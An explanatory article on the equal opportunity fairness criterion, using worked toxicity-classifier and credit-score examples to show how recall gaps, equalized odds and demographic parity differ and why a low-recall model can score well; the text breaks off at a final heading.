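# The equal opportunity criterion for classifiers, and why a low-recall model can look fair under it

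## What equal opportunity asks of a classifier

Equal opportunity is a fairness criterion for classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories such as "will repay" and "will default", or "toxic" and "not toxic". It requires a classifier to find the same share of the cases that truly belong to the target category in every group compared. Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed it in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) as a test for discrimination in fields such as credit, employment and criminal justice. It is now standard in fairness work. *Unequal Verdicts* (2026), a study of gender bias in fake-news detection by language models, uses it alongside equalized odds and demographic parity, and lists all three among the most common fairness metrics.

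Toxicity classifiers flag abusive comments so that a website can hide or review them. An auditor who worries that a classifier overlooks abuse in comments about some groups can use equal opportunity to check, by comparing the classifier's recall (the share of abusive comments it flags) for two groups. Because the criterion measures only the difference in recall between the groups, a model that catches almost no abuse can do very well on it.

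### The four outcomes and the rates built on them

A yes-or-no classifier can be right in two ways and wrong in two. Take a classifier that flags toxic comments, where a comment counts as toxic if human raters labelled it toxic. A toxic comment is a true positive if the classifier flags it and a false negative if it does not. A non-toxic comment is a false positive if the classifier flags it and a true negative if it does not.

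The usual rates all come from these four counts and differ mainly in their denominators. Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of toxic comments that the classifier flags. The false negative rate is the share of toxic comments that it misses. The false positive rate is the share of non-toxic comments that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are toxic. The base rate is the share of a group's comments that are toxic, which doesn't depend on the classifier.

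Suppose a test set contains 1,000 comments that mention group A, 200 of them toxic, and 1,000 comments that mention group B, 100 of them toxic. An auditor runs two classifiers on all 2,000 comments. The high-recall model flags most of the toxic comments and quite a few non-toxic ones, while the low-recall model flags very few comments at all.

| | High-recall model, group A | High-recall model, group B | Low-recall model, group A | Low-recall model, group B |
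|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Toxic comments | 200 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Base rate | 20% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| True positives | 160 | 72 | 10 | 4 |
| False negatives | 40 | 28 | 190 | 96 |
| False positives | 64 | 54 | 4 | 4 |
| True negatives | 736 | 846 | 796 | 896 |
| Recall | 80% | 72% | 5% | 4% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 28% | 95% | 96% |
| False positive rate | 8% | 6% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
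| Precision | 71.4% | 57.1% | 71.4% | 50% |
| Share of all comments flagged | 22.4% | 12.6% | 1.4% | 0.8% |

Some pairs of numbers look odd until you compare their denominators. In group B, the high-recall model flags only 6% of the non-toxic comments, yet 54 of its 126 flags are wrong, because non-toxic comments outnumber toxic ones nine to one. In group A, the two models have the same precision, although one finds 160 toxic comments and the other finds 10, because precision counts only the comments a model flags.

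### The definition and the recall gap

Hardt and colleagues write Y for the true outcome and Ŷ (read "Y-hat") for the classifier's prediction, each either 1 or 0. They also assume a protected attribute, meaning a characteristic such as race or sex on which the classifier should not discriminate. Their letter for the attribute is A, which would collide with group A of the example, so G can stand for the group here. A classifier satisfies equal opportunity if

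Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = A, Y = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = B, Y = 1).

The vertical bar means "given that". The equation means that among comments that really are toxic, the chance of a flag is the same whichever group the comment mentions. Each side of the equation is the recall for one group, so the condition requires the groups to have equal recall.

Some authors state the same condition as equal false negative rates. Since the classifier either flags a toxic comment or misses it, the false negative rate is 1 minus recall, and one line settles the equivalence:

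FNR(A) − FNR(B) = [1 − recall(A)] − [1 − recall(B)] = recall(B) − recall(A).

If either difference is zero, so is the other, and when they are not zero they have the same size.

Two groups almost never have exactly equal recall in real data, so auditors measure the recall gap, which is the absolute difference in recall between the groups, in percentage points. The gap is 80 − 72 = 8 points for the high-recall model and 5 − 4 = 1 point for the low-recall model.

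Software packages compute this quantity in slightly different ways. Fairlearn, an open-source toolkit, subtracts the smallest group recall from the largest, so it works for any number of groups. AIF360, another toolkit, returns the signed difference in recall between an "unprivileged" and a "privileged" group, so the user can see which has the lower recall. The absolute gap doesn't show this, so an auditor who reports it should also name the group with the lower recall.

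The low-recall model misses 286 of the 300 toxic comments, while the high-recall model misses 68. The Alan Turing Institute's *Equal Opportunity Difference*, a reference entry on the metric, describes a value of 0 as "perfect fairness". By that standard, the low-recall model is still clearly the better of the two, at one point short of perfect.

### Equalized odds, and the reason for dropping half of it

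Equal opportunity is the weaker of two criteria in the 2016 paper. The stronger one, equalized odds, requires the prediction to be independent of the group once the true outcome is fixed. For a yes-or-no classifier, this means that both recall and the false positive rate must be equal across groups. The high-recall model's recall differs across groups by 8 points, and its false positive rate differs by 2.

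The group with the highest false positive rate may not be the one with the highest false negative rate. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026), an audit of a content-moderation pipeline, broke down errors by the language of the item. Items with no clearly detected language had the highest false positive rate, 7.97 points above English. Vietnamese items had the highest false negative rate, 4.71 points above the unknown-language items. Which group an auditor would have named as badly served therefore depends on whether they looked at false alarms or missed content. Neither difference passed the audit's significance test, since some of the groups were tiny, so the figures are better as an illustration than as evidence of bias.

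Hardt and colleagues justify dropping the requirement of equal false positive rates by noting that in many decisions one outcome is desirable, such as repaying a loan, being admitted to a college or receiving a promotion. They call this the "advantaged" outcome and code it as Y = 1. Equal opportunity then requires that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting it in every group. It leaves open how the lender treats people who would default. Both the name and the moral appeal come from this reading, since someone who would have repaid but was refused has a stronger complaint than someone who would have defaulted. In toxicity classification, by contrast, a positive prediction is bad for the comment's author because it flags the comment.

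Having one fewer constraint also gives a decision maker more room to be accurate, and the credit study below measures how much.

Google's *Fairness*, a course unit for developers, recommends equal opportunity where one label is clearly preferred, and equalized odds where errors on both labels matter equally. Its worked example has 80 college applicants in a majority group, 35 of them qualified, and 20 in a minority group, 15 of them qualified. The model admits 14 applicants from the majority and 6 from the minority, all of them qualified. Recall is 40% in both groups, so the model satisfies equal opportunity even though it rejects 30 of the 50 qualified applicants.

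The condition takes the label Y as given, which some critics object to. In *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning*, Gajane and Pechenizkiy (2017) connect the criterion to equality of opportunity in John Rawls's theory of justice and relay an objection that this ideal ignores how race or gender shapes people's prospects before any decision is made. In the statistical version, people whom past discrimination kept from becoming "qualified" have Y = 0, so the calculation excludes them. Hardt and colleagues accept part of this objection. They warn that the measurement of the target may itself be biased and call for scrutinizing it in each field of use.

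### Demographic parity and the two objections to it

Demographic parity was the more familiar idea in 2016. It requires the classifier to say yes equally often in every group, whatever the true outcomes:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = B).

Demographic parity requires a toxicity model to flag the same share of all comments in each group. The high-recall model flags 22.4% of the comments about group A and 12.6% of those about group B, a gap of 9.8 points. The low-recall model's gap is 0.6 points.

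Hardt and colleagues raise two objections to demographic parity, both of which they trace to earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and co-authors. The first is that it does not ensure fairness. A bank could accept qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, and still satisfy demographic parity as long as it accepted the same percentage of each group. This can happen without malice when the bank has little training data on the second group and its model is close to guessing there. A toxicity classifier could likewise satisfy demographic parity exactly by flagging 100 toxic comments about A and 100 harmless ones about B, even though its recall would be 50% for A and zero for B.

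Their second objection is that demographic parity can rule out a perfect classifier. If the base rates differ, a classifier that makes no mistakes must flag a larger share of one group. In the running example, it would flag 20% of the comments about A and 10% of those about B, and so fail demographic parity by 10 percentage points. It would still satisfy equal opportunity and equalized odds, because its recall is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in both groups. Hardt and colleagues emphasize that a perfect predictor always passes their tests, and they argue that this brings fairness into line with the ordinary aim of building accurate models. They also note that a classifier can pass without being accurate, since one that gives every case the same answer passes too.

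A short calculation shows how the three criteria fit together. If p is a group's base rate, r its recall and f its false positive rate, then

share flagged = p × r + (1 − p) × f.

For the high-recall model in group A, this gives 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.224, the 22.4% shown in the table. If equalized odds holds, both groups have the same r and the same f, so their flag rates differ by (p(A) − p(B)) × (r − f). When base rates differ, that product is zero only if r = f, in which case the classifier flags toxic and harmless comments equally often and is useless. So a useful classifier cannot satisfy both equalized odds and demographic parity when base rates differ. Equal opportunity lets f vary between the groups, so it can be combined with demographic parity. Google's course unit gives an example in which 25% of each group is accepted and recall is 33% in both.

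The one real advantage of demographic parity is that it needs no true labels. Gajane and Pechenizkiy count this in its favour where labels are unreliable, and they mention employment, housing, credit and criminal justice as fields with well-documented discrimination. Not needing labels is also convenient when cases arrive over time. In *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, Kher, Do and colleagues (2026) developed a method that picks the best of several models as cases arrive, and tested it on 56 language models that classified online comments from the CivilComments dataset as toxic or non-toxic. They scored each model by its accuracy minus a weight times its demographic parity gap. The method can update that gap as soon as a model classifies a comment, but they point out that with equal opportunity the update has to wait for the true label.

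The choice therefore depends partly on what an auditor can observe. An auditor with trustworthy toxicity labels has little reason to settle for flag rates, which reflect both the classifier's mistakes and the real difference between the groups.

### What "oblivious" means

All three criteria are oblivious, Hardt and colleagues' term for measures that depend only on the joint distribution of the true outcome, the prediction and the group. Each of these takes two values, so the distribution has eight cells. For each toxicity model, the cells are the eight counts of true and false positives and negatives in the table above. Anyone with those counts can compute every gap mentioned so far without knowing the wording of the comments, the features the model relies on or how its developers trained it.

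An oblivious test is useful to outside auditors because it doesn't require scoring formulas or training data, which companies often keep secret. But it cannot distinguish between some situations that people would judge quite differently, as Hardt and colleagues prove with a pair of invented scenarios.

In one scenario, a feature such as a driving record tracks the outcome directly, while another, such as the languages spoken at home, only indicates a person's group. Because the groups differ in how often the outcome occurs, the most accurate score adjusts the driving record up or down according to group, which looks like profiling. In the other, wealth alone determines the chance of repayment, and wealth happens to differ between the groups. The most accurate score is wealth itself, and using it does not seem directly discriminatory.

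The profiling and wealth cases have the same joint distribution of score, outcome and group. Group and outcome are each coded as +1 or −1. In the profiling case, the score is the sum of the two codes and random noise from a standard normal distribution. In the wealth case, the distribution of wealth is chosen to produce the same joint distribution. In both cases, a cutoff at zero gives a recall of about 98% in one group and 50% in the other, so equal opportunity fails by about 48 points. No statistic computed from these three variables can show which case produced the failure. To find out, an investigator has to learn what the features mean and what causes what.

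### The credit-score study

Hardt and colleagues tested their criteria on American credit scores, with race as the protected attribute. They describe the data as 301,536 TransRisk scores from 2003, produced by the credit bureau TransUnion. The data come from the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007), where 301,536 is the number of people whose credit records the Federal Reserve obtained. About a fifth of them had no score, and 232,467 had both of the scores used in that study. The Federal Reserve also found that Black and Hispanic people had lower scores on average than non-Hispanic white people and Asian people, which is why different fairness rules lead to different lending decisions.

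The outcome of interest is default, which here means falling at least 90 days behind on any account during the follow-up period. Y = 1 stands for people who did not default. Lenders commonly used a score of 620 as the cutoff for their best rates, and that score corresponded to a default rate of 18%. The study therefore imagines a lender who breaks even at that rate. For such a lender, a loan to someone who defaults costs 82/18, or about 4.6 times, as much as turning away someone who would have repaid. (Out of 100 borrowers at the cutoff, 82 gains of 18 units cancel 18 losses of 82 units.)

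The authors then worked out the most profitable score cutoffs under five policies.

| Policy | Rule for the cutoffs | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | A separate cutoff for each group, wherever profit is highest | 100% |
| Race-blind | One cutoff for everybody | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | The same share of non-defaulters qualifies in every group | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | The same share of non-defaulters and the same share of defaulters qualify in every group | 80.2% |
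| Demographic parity | The same share of all people qualifies in every group | 69.8% |

Equal opportunity cost the lender 7.2% of the maximum profit, equalized odds 19.8%, and demographic parity 30.2%. The scores predicted default best among white borrowers, and equal opportunity lets the lender use that extra accuracy. Equalized odds requires the lender to classify everyone as poorly as the group that is hardest to predict. It also requires the lender to set two cutoffs per group and decide at random for people who fall between them.

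The race-blind policy applied a single cutoff to everyone and kept nearly all the profit, but its recall was unequal. Black people who would have repaid had a much harder time qualifying than other people who would have repaid. Removing race from the inputs would not guarantee equal recall either, because other features can encode race. Hardt and colleagues observe that a race-blind rule then becomes the maximum-profit rule. Under demographic parity, Black people who would have repaid qualified more easily than others who would have repaid.

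The argument for equal opportunity rests on incentives as much as on profit. Under the maximum-profit policy, a lender that predicts badly for a small group can refuse most of its members at little cost. Under equal opportunity, the lender must approve the same share of good borrowers in that group as in others, and if it cannot tell them from bad ones, it pays for the resulting defaults. The lender can reduce that cost by collecting better data, which applicants rejected under the maximum-profit policy could not do.

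The percentages hold for one assumed cost ratio and one definition of default. The paper uses default on any account, which is far more common than default on a particular new loan (about 2% at the same cutoff), because the higher rate shows the contrast between equalized odds and equal opportunity more clearly. Under any cost ratio or definition of default, equal opportunity can never cost the lender more than equalized odds, because it is a looser constraint. Demographic parity's position at the bottom of the ranking depends on how much the groups differ.

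The study also includes only one lender. *Fairness under Competition* (2025) examines markets with several lenders and finds that borrowers can face quite unequal chances across the market even when every lender satisfies equal opportunity.

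## Choosing the groups and the errors to compare in toxicity classification

Before computing a gap for a toxicity classifier, an auditor has to decide how to sort comments into groups and which of the classifier's errors to compare. Grouping is simpler for loan applications because each concerns one applicant. A comment has an author and may also mention or attack other people, so the auditor has to choose whose group counts.

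### Mentioned, attacked or writing

The easiest way to form groups is to sort comments by the people they mention, as in the running example. For *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) asked crowd raters questions such as "What genders are referenced in the comment?" and gave them a list of answers. Raters can recognize references that a search for identity words would miss, such as "same-sex marriage".

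A toxic comment that mentions a group doesn't always attack it, though. A comment that calls a male politician a moron for courting women voters is toxic and mentions women, but a classifier that catches it raises its recall for women without protecting them. An auditor who cares about protection would rather sort comments by the people they attack, but *Fairly Accurate* (Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease, 2025) reports that most toxicity datasets lack labels that detailed. The paper uses a corpus that records every group a post is "directed at or about", which merges mention and attack. One harmless post in it says that women and non-white people face disadvantages in hiring, and it counts towards six racial and ethnic groups. Another tells a "jihadi" to go back where he came from, and it counts as targeting Middle Eastern people even though it never names them.

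Sorting comments by author is harder still, because researchers seldom know who wrote them. Many studies of Twitter data use dialect as a stand-in. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) describes a common tool for this, a language model trained on 60 million tweets. It estimates the probability that a tweet belongs to each of four dialect categories, including African American English. In *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework*, Halevy, Harris and colleagues (2021) used a probability cutoff of 0.6 for African American English, while the tool's creators had used 0.8. The lower cutoff gave them more tweets, but also some that probably weren't in African American English.

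Suppose a Black author writes, in African American English, that a Muslim neighbour is a fool for trusting a white landlord. Grouping comments by who is mentioned puts this one in both the Muslim group and the white group. Grouping by who is attacked puts it at most in the Muslim group, and arguably in none, since it insults one man and not his religion. Grouping by author puts it in the Black group. If a classifier misses this comment, its measured recall falls for different groups under each rule.

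### Who bears each error

A missed toxic comment harms the people it attacks, while wrongly flagging a harmless comment takes away its writer's chance to speak. Gupta and colleagues treat protection from toxic content as a good that moderation distributes, so a difference between groups in the rate of missed toxic comments can be a matter of distributive justice. Equal recall across the groups that comments attack then means equal protection, and equal false positive rates across groups of commenters mean equal treatment of speakers.

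The other combinations of group and error have meanings too, and it is easy to compute one while intending another.

| Comments sorted by | Equal recall means | Equal false positive rates mean |
|---|---|---|
| People attacked, or mentioned as a stand-in | Abuse of each group is equally likely to be caught | Harmless talk about each group is equally likely to stay up |
| Author | Abusive authors in each group are equally likely to be caught | Harmless authors in each group are equally likely to be left alone |

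The same people can suffer from both errors. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, argue that both come from judging a message by its vocabulary instead of by what it does. A system that does this flags harmless messages in a dialect whose ordinary words resemble abuse, and misses abuse that takes an unfamiliar form. Two of the three work for the company Tuteliq, and their broader claim that systems should look for harmful behaviour remains untested. They did test five open moderation systems in eleven languages, and one system made both errors most often in the same language. They also found that when an auditor reports only false positives, the language a system handles worst can look the most fairly treated. A system that recognizes little in a language may flag few messages in it, whether harmful or harmless.

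### One name for two different rates

Because a positive prediction helps a loan applicant but counts against a comment's author, some researchers use "equality of opportunity" to mean equal false positive rates instead of equal recall.

Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice*, studied a Google classifier that predicts whether an item breaks a product policy. The system takes what they call adverse action against items above a threshold. They state equality of opportunity as

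P(ŷ = 0 | s = 0, y = 0) = P(ŷ = 0 | s = 1, y = 0),

where s is the group and y = 0 marks an item that follows the policy. The equation says that acceptable items have the same chance of being left alone in both groups, and so the same false positive rate. This departs from the letter of the 2016 definition, which conditions on Y = 1, but it fits the idea of an "advantaged" outcome. If Y = 1 had stood for an acceptable item and Ŷ = 1 for leaving it up, the 2016 formula would have produced the same condition.

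The choice greatly affected the findings. The false positive rate was 5.3 times as high for one sensitive group of users as for everyone else, and 2.18 times as high for a second group. Yet the limited data suggested that the classifier generally missed a smaller share of violations from such groups, so an auditor comparing only recall would have concluded that it performed better on them.

A reader can tell which rate a paper reports from the condition in its formula. If toxic is coded as 1, conditioning on y = 1 gives recall and conditioning on y = 0 gives the false positive rate. If there is no formula, the reader can check the denominator, which is the number of toxic comments for recall and of non-toxic comments for the false positive rate. The coding also needs checking, because if acceptable comments are coded as 1, the "true positive rate" is the share of acceptable comments left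 up. In the running example, the high-recall model has a gap of 8 points under one reading of "equality of opportunity" and 2 under the other.

### Comparing similar comments

Even after the group and the error are chosen, one group's comments may be harder to classify than another's. Beutel and colleagues found that, among items reviewers judged acceptable, one sensitive group had more that came close to breaking the policy. Such items drew more false positives in every group, which explained part of the gap in false positive rates. To correct for this, they compared false positive rates among items with similar average ratings and then averaged the differences.

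Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, applied a stricter control by holding the sentence fixed. They used HateCheck, a suite of test statements that contains 421 sentence templates (325 hateful and 96 not) with a version for each of seven groups. For each template, they subtracted the classifier's average error on the other six groups' versions from its error on one group's version. They then averaged these differences over the templates.

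All four large language models used as classifiers had a balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of harmless statements left unflagged) above 0.95. Hy4 Preview still missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups. For DeepSeek Flash, the difference was 4.4 percentage points. Hy4 Preview did not flag "I really can't stand women like you", and its output described the sentence as personal dislike of an individual. It classified the same sentence about trans people as hate speech.

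GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. When Wang and Song compared only identical sentences, the excess fell to 3.6 points. Of the 13 false alarms on statements about Black people, 8 involved slurs used by members of the group among themselves, and the suite includes such statements for only some groups. Much of the false positive gap therefore came from the mix of sentences, whereas the gap in missed hate remained when the sentences were identical. The sentences are artificial and all four models come from Chinese developers, so the sizes of the gaps may not carry over to real comments or other models.

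### The Civil Comments data

Much of the research on recall gaps in toxicity classifiers uses Civil Comments, the dataset on which Kher and colleagues tested their selection method. It contains about 1.8 million public comments from news sites. Jigsaw, the Google unit where Borkan and colleagues worked, added labels for toxicity and for the identities that comments mention.

Raters chose from "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic". The guidelines define toxicity broadly, as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable content that would make someone want to leave a conversation. According to the TensorFlow catalogue, raters saw each comment without the one it replied to, so sarcasm or a quoted insult could easily mislead them.

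Each label is a number between 0 and 1, the fraction of raters who chose it, according to Hugging Face's *civil comments* page. Calculating recall requires yes-or-no labels, so researchers have to pick a cutoff, commonly 0.5. With that cutoff, a comment that four in ten raters called toxic counts as non-toxic, and flagging it is a false positive. This cutoff is separate from the classifier's decision threshold, the score above which it flags a comment, although many studies set both to 0.5.

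Only about 450,000 of the comments have identity labels. They are not a random sample, because Jigsaw used models to preselect some of them so that raters would see enough comments with identity content. The base rate of toxicity varies widely between groups. About 8% of all comments are toxic, compared with 13.7% of those that mention women, 15.0% for men, 21.3% for transgender people and 28.4% for gay people. Some groups are small. For example, 1,291 comments mention heterosexual people, and only about 294 of those are toxic, which limits how precisely anyone can estimate recall for that group.

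Differences in base rates can also lead a classifier to treat a group's name as a sign of abuse. If the word "gay" often appears in abusive training comments, for example, a model can learn to score comments containing it as more toxic. This well-documented fault turns more harmless comments into false positives. It can also push toxic comments over the threshold, which increases recall. A group whose name raises scores can therefore have the best recall and the worst false positive rate, and an auditor who looked only at recall would think the classifier served that group well.

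### Borkan's measures

Borkan and colleagues look for this kind of fault without choosing a threshold, by comparing how a classifier ranks comments. They start with the AUC, or area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. An AUC of 1 means every toxic comment outscores every non-toxic one, while random scores would give an AUC of 0.5.

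They divide the test set into comments that mention a group (the subgroup) and all others (the background), then split each part into toxic and non-toxic comments. Suppose a classifier gives eight comments these scores:

| | Non-toxic | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.10, 0.20 | 0.60, 0.80 |
| Subgroup | 0.50, 0.70 | 0.90, 0.95 |

**Subgroup AUC** uses only comments that mention the group. Both toxic comments score higher than both non-toxic ones, so all four pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 1.

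**BPSN (background positive, subgroup negative) AUC** compares toxic comments from the background with non-toxic comments that mention the group. The toxic comment scores higher in three of the four pairs, but the non-toxic comment at 0.70 outscores the toxic one at 0.60, so the value is 0.75. A low BPSN AUC suggests false positives for the group.

The "BNSP" in **BNSP AUC** stands for "background negative, subgroup positive". The metric compares non-toxic background comments with toxic comments that mention the group. All four pairs are in order, so the value is 1. A low BNSP AUC suggests that the classifier will miss toxic comments that mention the group.

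A high subgroup AUC with a low BPSN AUC is typical of the identity-word fault, in which the classifier can tell toxic from harmless comments within the group but scores the whole group too high. On artificial test sentences, an early version of Perspective, Jigsaw's public toxicity scorer, had a BNSP AUC of 1.0 for the word "homosexual" but a BPSN AUC of 0.43. Harmless sentences with the word scored higher than toxic sentences without it more than half the time. After Jigsaw added more non-toxic training examples containing identity words, the BPSN AUC rose to 0.91. On real comments, the improvement was mainly in those under 100 characters.

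Borkan and colleagues also turn the recall gap into a measure that needs no threshold. Their positive average equality gap is

½ − P(a random toxic background comment outscores a random toxic subgroup comment).

The measure ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, and a positive value means that toxic comments about the group tend to get higher scores than other toxic comments. It is zero if equal opportunity holds at every threshold. It can also be zero when equal opportunity fails, because a gap in one direction at low thresholds can cancel a gap in the other direction at high ones.

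In the eight-comment example, both toxic subgroup comments score higher than both toxic background comments, so the measure takes its maximum value, 0.5. The recall gap, however, depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.55, recall is 100% in both groups and the gap is zero, though the classifier wrongly flags half of the harmless subgroup comments. At 0.75, it flags no harmless comments, but recall is 50% in the background and 100% in the subgroup.

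Each AUC compares toxic with non-toxic comments pair by pair, so it does not depend on base rates. This is useful when base rates differ as much as they do in Civil Comments. But a classifier can rank comments well and still catch no toxic ones. A threshold of 0.97 would flag none of the eight comments, and all of these measures would stay the same.

### Surana's comparison of three training methods

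In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, Surana (2026) applied these measures to a small language model, DistilBERT, trained on Civil Comments. Surana drew 200,000 comments, used 160,000 for training and split the rest evenly between validation and testing. The cutoff for labels and the threshold for flagging were both 0.5.

The study compares three ways of training the model:

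- Standard training minimizes the average error over all comments and pays no attention to groups.
- Reweighted training gives more weight to comments from rare combinations of identity and label, such as toxic comments that mention Jewish people.
- Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization) adjusts the weights during training and shifts them towards whichever combination the model currently handles worst.

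With standard training, the overall AUC was 0.940 and the error rate was 5.35%. That error rate is only a modest improvement on a classifier that flags nothing, which would be wrong on about 8% of comments. The BPSN AUC was much lower than the overall AUC for several groups, including 0.764 for comments that mention Black people and 0.780 for those that mention white people. The BNSP AUC was about 0.95 or higher where Surana could measure it. This combination of low BPSN AUC and high BNSP AUC is again the pattern of the identity-word fault.

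Surana reports two gaps between each group and the background. The error gap is the difference in overall error rate. The calibration gap is the difference in how closely scores match the share of comments that are toxic. In a well-calibrated model, about 80% of the comments with scores near 0.8 are toxic. To measure calibration, Surana sorted the scores into 15 bins, compared the average score in each bin with the share of its comments that were toxic, and averaged the differences.

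| Group mentioned | Test comments | Error gap, standard | Error gap, reweighted | Error gap, Group DRO | Calibration gap, standard | Calibration gap, reweighted | Calibration gap, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 276 | 19.9 | 21.7 | 20.5 | 7.7 | 23.2 | 1.7 |
| Black | 146 | 16.7 | 22.8 | 14.7 | 8.5 | 23.0 | 2.7 |
| Gay or lesbian | 129 | 16.5 | 12.6 | 13.7 | 8.7 | 15.3 | −0.4 |
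| Jewish | 83 | 11.6 | not reported | not reported | 13.4 | 16.0 | 1.1 |
| Muslim | 247 | 9.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 | 6.1 | 9.2 | −1.4 |
| Male | 506 | 5.1 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 3.3 | 8.5 | 1.0 |
| Christian | 474 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 3.2 | 4.9 | −0.8 |
| Female | 566 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 6.9 | 0.7 |

(All gaps are in percentage points.)

Both alternatives to standard training raised the BPSN AUC for every group and lowered the BNSP AUC wherever Surana could measure it. For comments that mention white people, reweighting raised the BPSN AUC from 0.780 to 0.884 and lowered the BNSP AUC from 0.948 to 0.830. The model became less likely to rank harmless comments about the group as more toxic than abusive comments that don't mention it, but more likely to rank abusive comments about the group as less toxic than harmless ones that don't mention it. The subgroup AUC stayed the same, so the model got no better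 at telling toxic from harmless comments within a group.

Both methods narrowed the error gaps for comments that mention gay, Muslim or Christian people, and widened them for those that mention white people, men or women. For comments that mention Black people, reweighting widened the gap and Group DRO narrowed it. Reweighting also widened every calibration gap. Group DRO left no calibration gap that Surana could distinguish from zero, but only because calibration was now poor for all comments. The background's calibration error rose from 1 point under standard training to 11.8 points.

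Surana also tried to correct the models after training. Giving each group its own threshold reduced the error gap for white people from 19.9 to 19.7 points but increased the gap for Muslims from 9.3 to 11.2. Excluding the 30% of comments with the standard model's least confident predictions lowered its overall error rate to 0.75%, but the gap for white people was still 11.4 points. Many of the remaining errors for that group were confident predictions. For example, the model gave a score of 0.68 to the harmless comment "Cops shoot white folks about half as often as black folks."

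These error gaps differ from recall gaps because an error rate counts both missed toxic comments and false alarms, and it depends on the base rate. In the running example, the high-recall model is wrong on 10.4% of the comments about A and 8.2% of those about B, so its error gap is 2.2 points, while its recall gap is 8. The low-recall model's error rates are 19.4% and 10%, so its error gap is 9.4 points, while its recall gap is 1. Its error gap is large because it misses nearly all toxic comments, and a larger share of the comments about A are toxic. Part of Surana's error gaps may likewise reflect how often comments about each group are toxic.

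The study also covers only one small model, which did little better than chance (an AUC of 0.564) on a second dataset, HateXplain. Four of the eight groups had fewer than 50 toxic test comments, too few for a stable BNSP AUC, let alone a reliable recall figure. Small groups also tend to show larger calibration errors by chance, since each bin holds only a few comments, so the 13.4-point error for the 83 comments about Jewish people may well be too high. Surana describes counting each comment only under the first identity it mentions, but the eight groups and the background of 18,217 add up to 20,644, more than the 20,000 comments in the test set.

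### When the labels are biased

Calculating recall means treating the raters' labels as correct. Hardt and colleagues advise anyone using their criterion to "choose reliable target variables". This is easier in lending, where defaults are recorded, than in moderation, where raters have to judge what is toxic. Beutel and colleagues assume that their raters are unbiased, and note that this is hard to check.

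In the running example, suppose that 40 of the 200 comments about A that raters labelled toxic are harmless, and that the high-recall model, having learned from similar labels, flags them all. Then A has 160 abusive comments, the model catches 120, and its true recall is 75% instead of 80%. The gap with B shrinks from 8 points to 3, and the audit counts the 40 wrongly flagged comments as correct detections.

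Suppose instead that raters overlooked 50 abusive comments about B and the model missed them too. True recall for B would be 72 out of 150, or 48%. The true gap would be 32 points, but the audit would still show 8.

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) found evidence of both kinds of mistake. Raters who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black posts toxic and more likely to call posts in African American English toxic. The first tendency leaves some abuse of Black people out of the recall calculation, and the second causes some harmless posts by Black authors to be labeled toxic.

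Sap et al. (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, showed that models trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. When they told raters which dialect a tweet was in, the raters were significantly less likely to call it offensive, so at least some of the problem comes from the labelling. *How AI Fails* (2025) suggests that changing the threshold would not solve it. It found that a toxicity model's false positive rate was higher for African American English than for standard American English at every threshold except the extremes.

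Halevy and colleagues show how such labels affect a comparison of recall. They combined four Twitter datasets, in which raters had labelled 94% of the tweets in African American English toxic, compared with 36% of those in standard American English. Some of that difference may arise because researchers often collected the tweets by searching for terms from a list of hate speech. A standard classifier trained on the combined data missed 0.8% of the toxic tweets in African American English and 15.6% of those in standard American English. Its recall was therefore nearly 15 percentage points higher for African American English, but it also wrongly flagged 30% of the non-toxic tweets in that dialect, compared with 4.6% in standard American English.

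For this reason, they treat a higher miss rate on African American English as a possible improvement. They built a system that passes flagged tweets in that dialect to a second classifier trained on it, and the miss rate doubled to 1.6%. They then read the 17 tweets in the dialect on which the new system disagreed with the raters' labels, and judged that the raters had mislabelled 6 of them, including one labelled toxic that was about living in the ghetto and eating cottage cheese three times a day.

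Even careful raters can produce the wrong labels if the definition doesn't suit the audit. In the study by Wang and Song, all four models misclassified the same 26 statements. Of these, 24 were abuse of individuals or of groups that HateCheck does not treat as protected, such as "You are human garbage," so HateCheck labels them non-hateful. Most people would call them toxic by the definition used for Civil Comments, and the models' flags would then count as correct.

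An auditor can check labels before relying on them by having different groups of people label the same comments. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) compared labels from three separate pools of American raters, one African American, one LGBTQ, and one of people who were neither. If the recall gap changes a good deal depending on whose labels the auditor uses, the gap partly reflects the raters, and a better classifier alone won't close it.

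## Why the gap shrinks when recall is low

Even when the labels are accurate, a model can have a small recall gap because it misses most of the positives in both groups. The gap is the difference between the two groups' recalls, so if both are close to zero, the gap must be too.

### Trivial classifiers that pass

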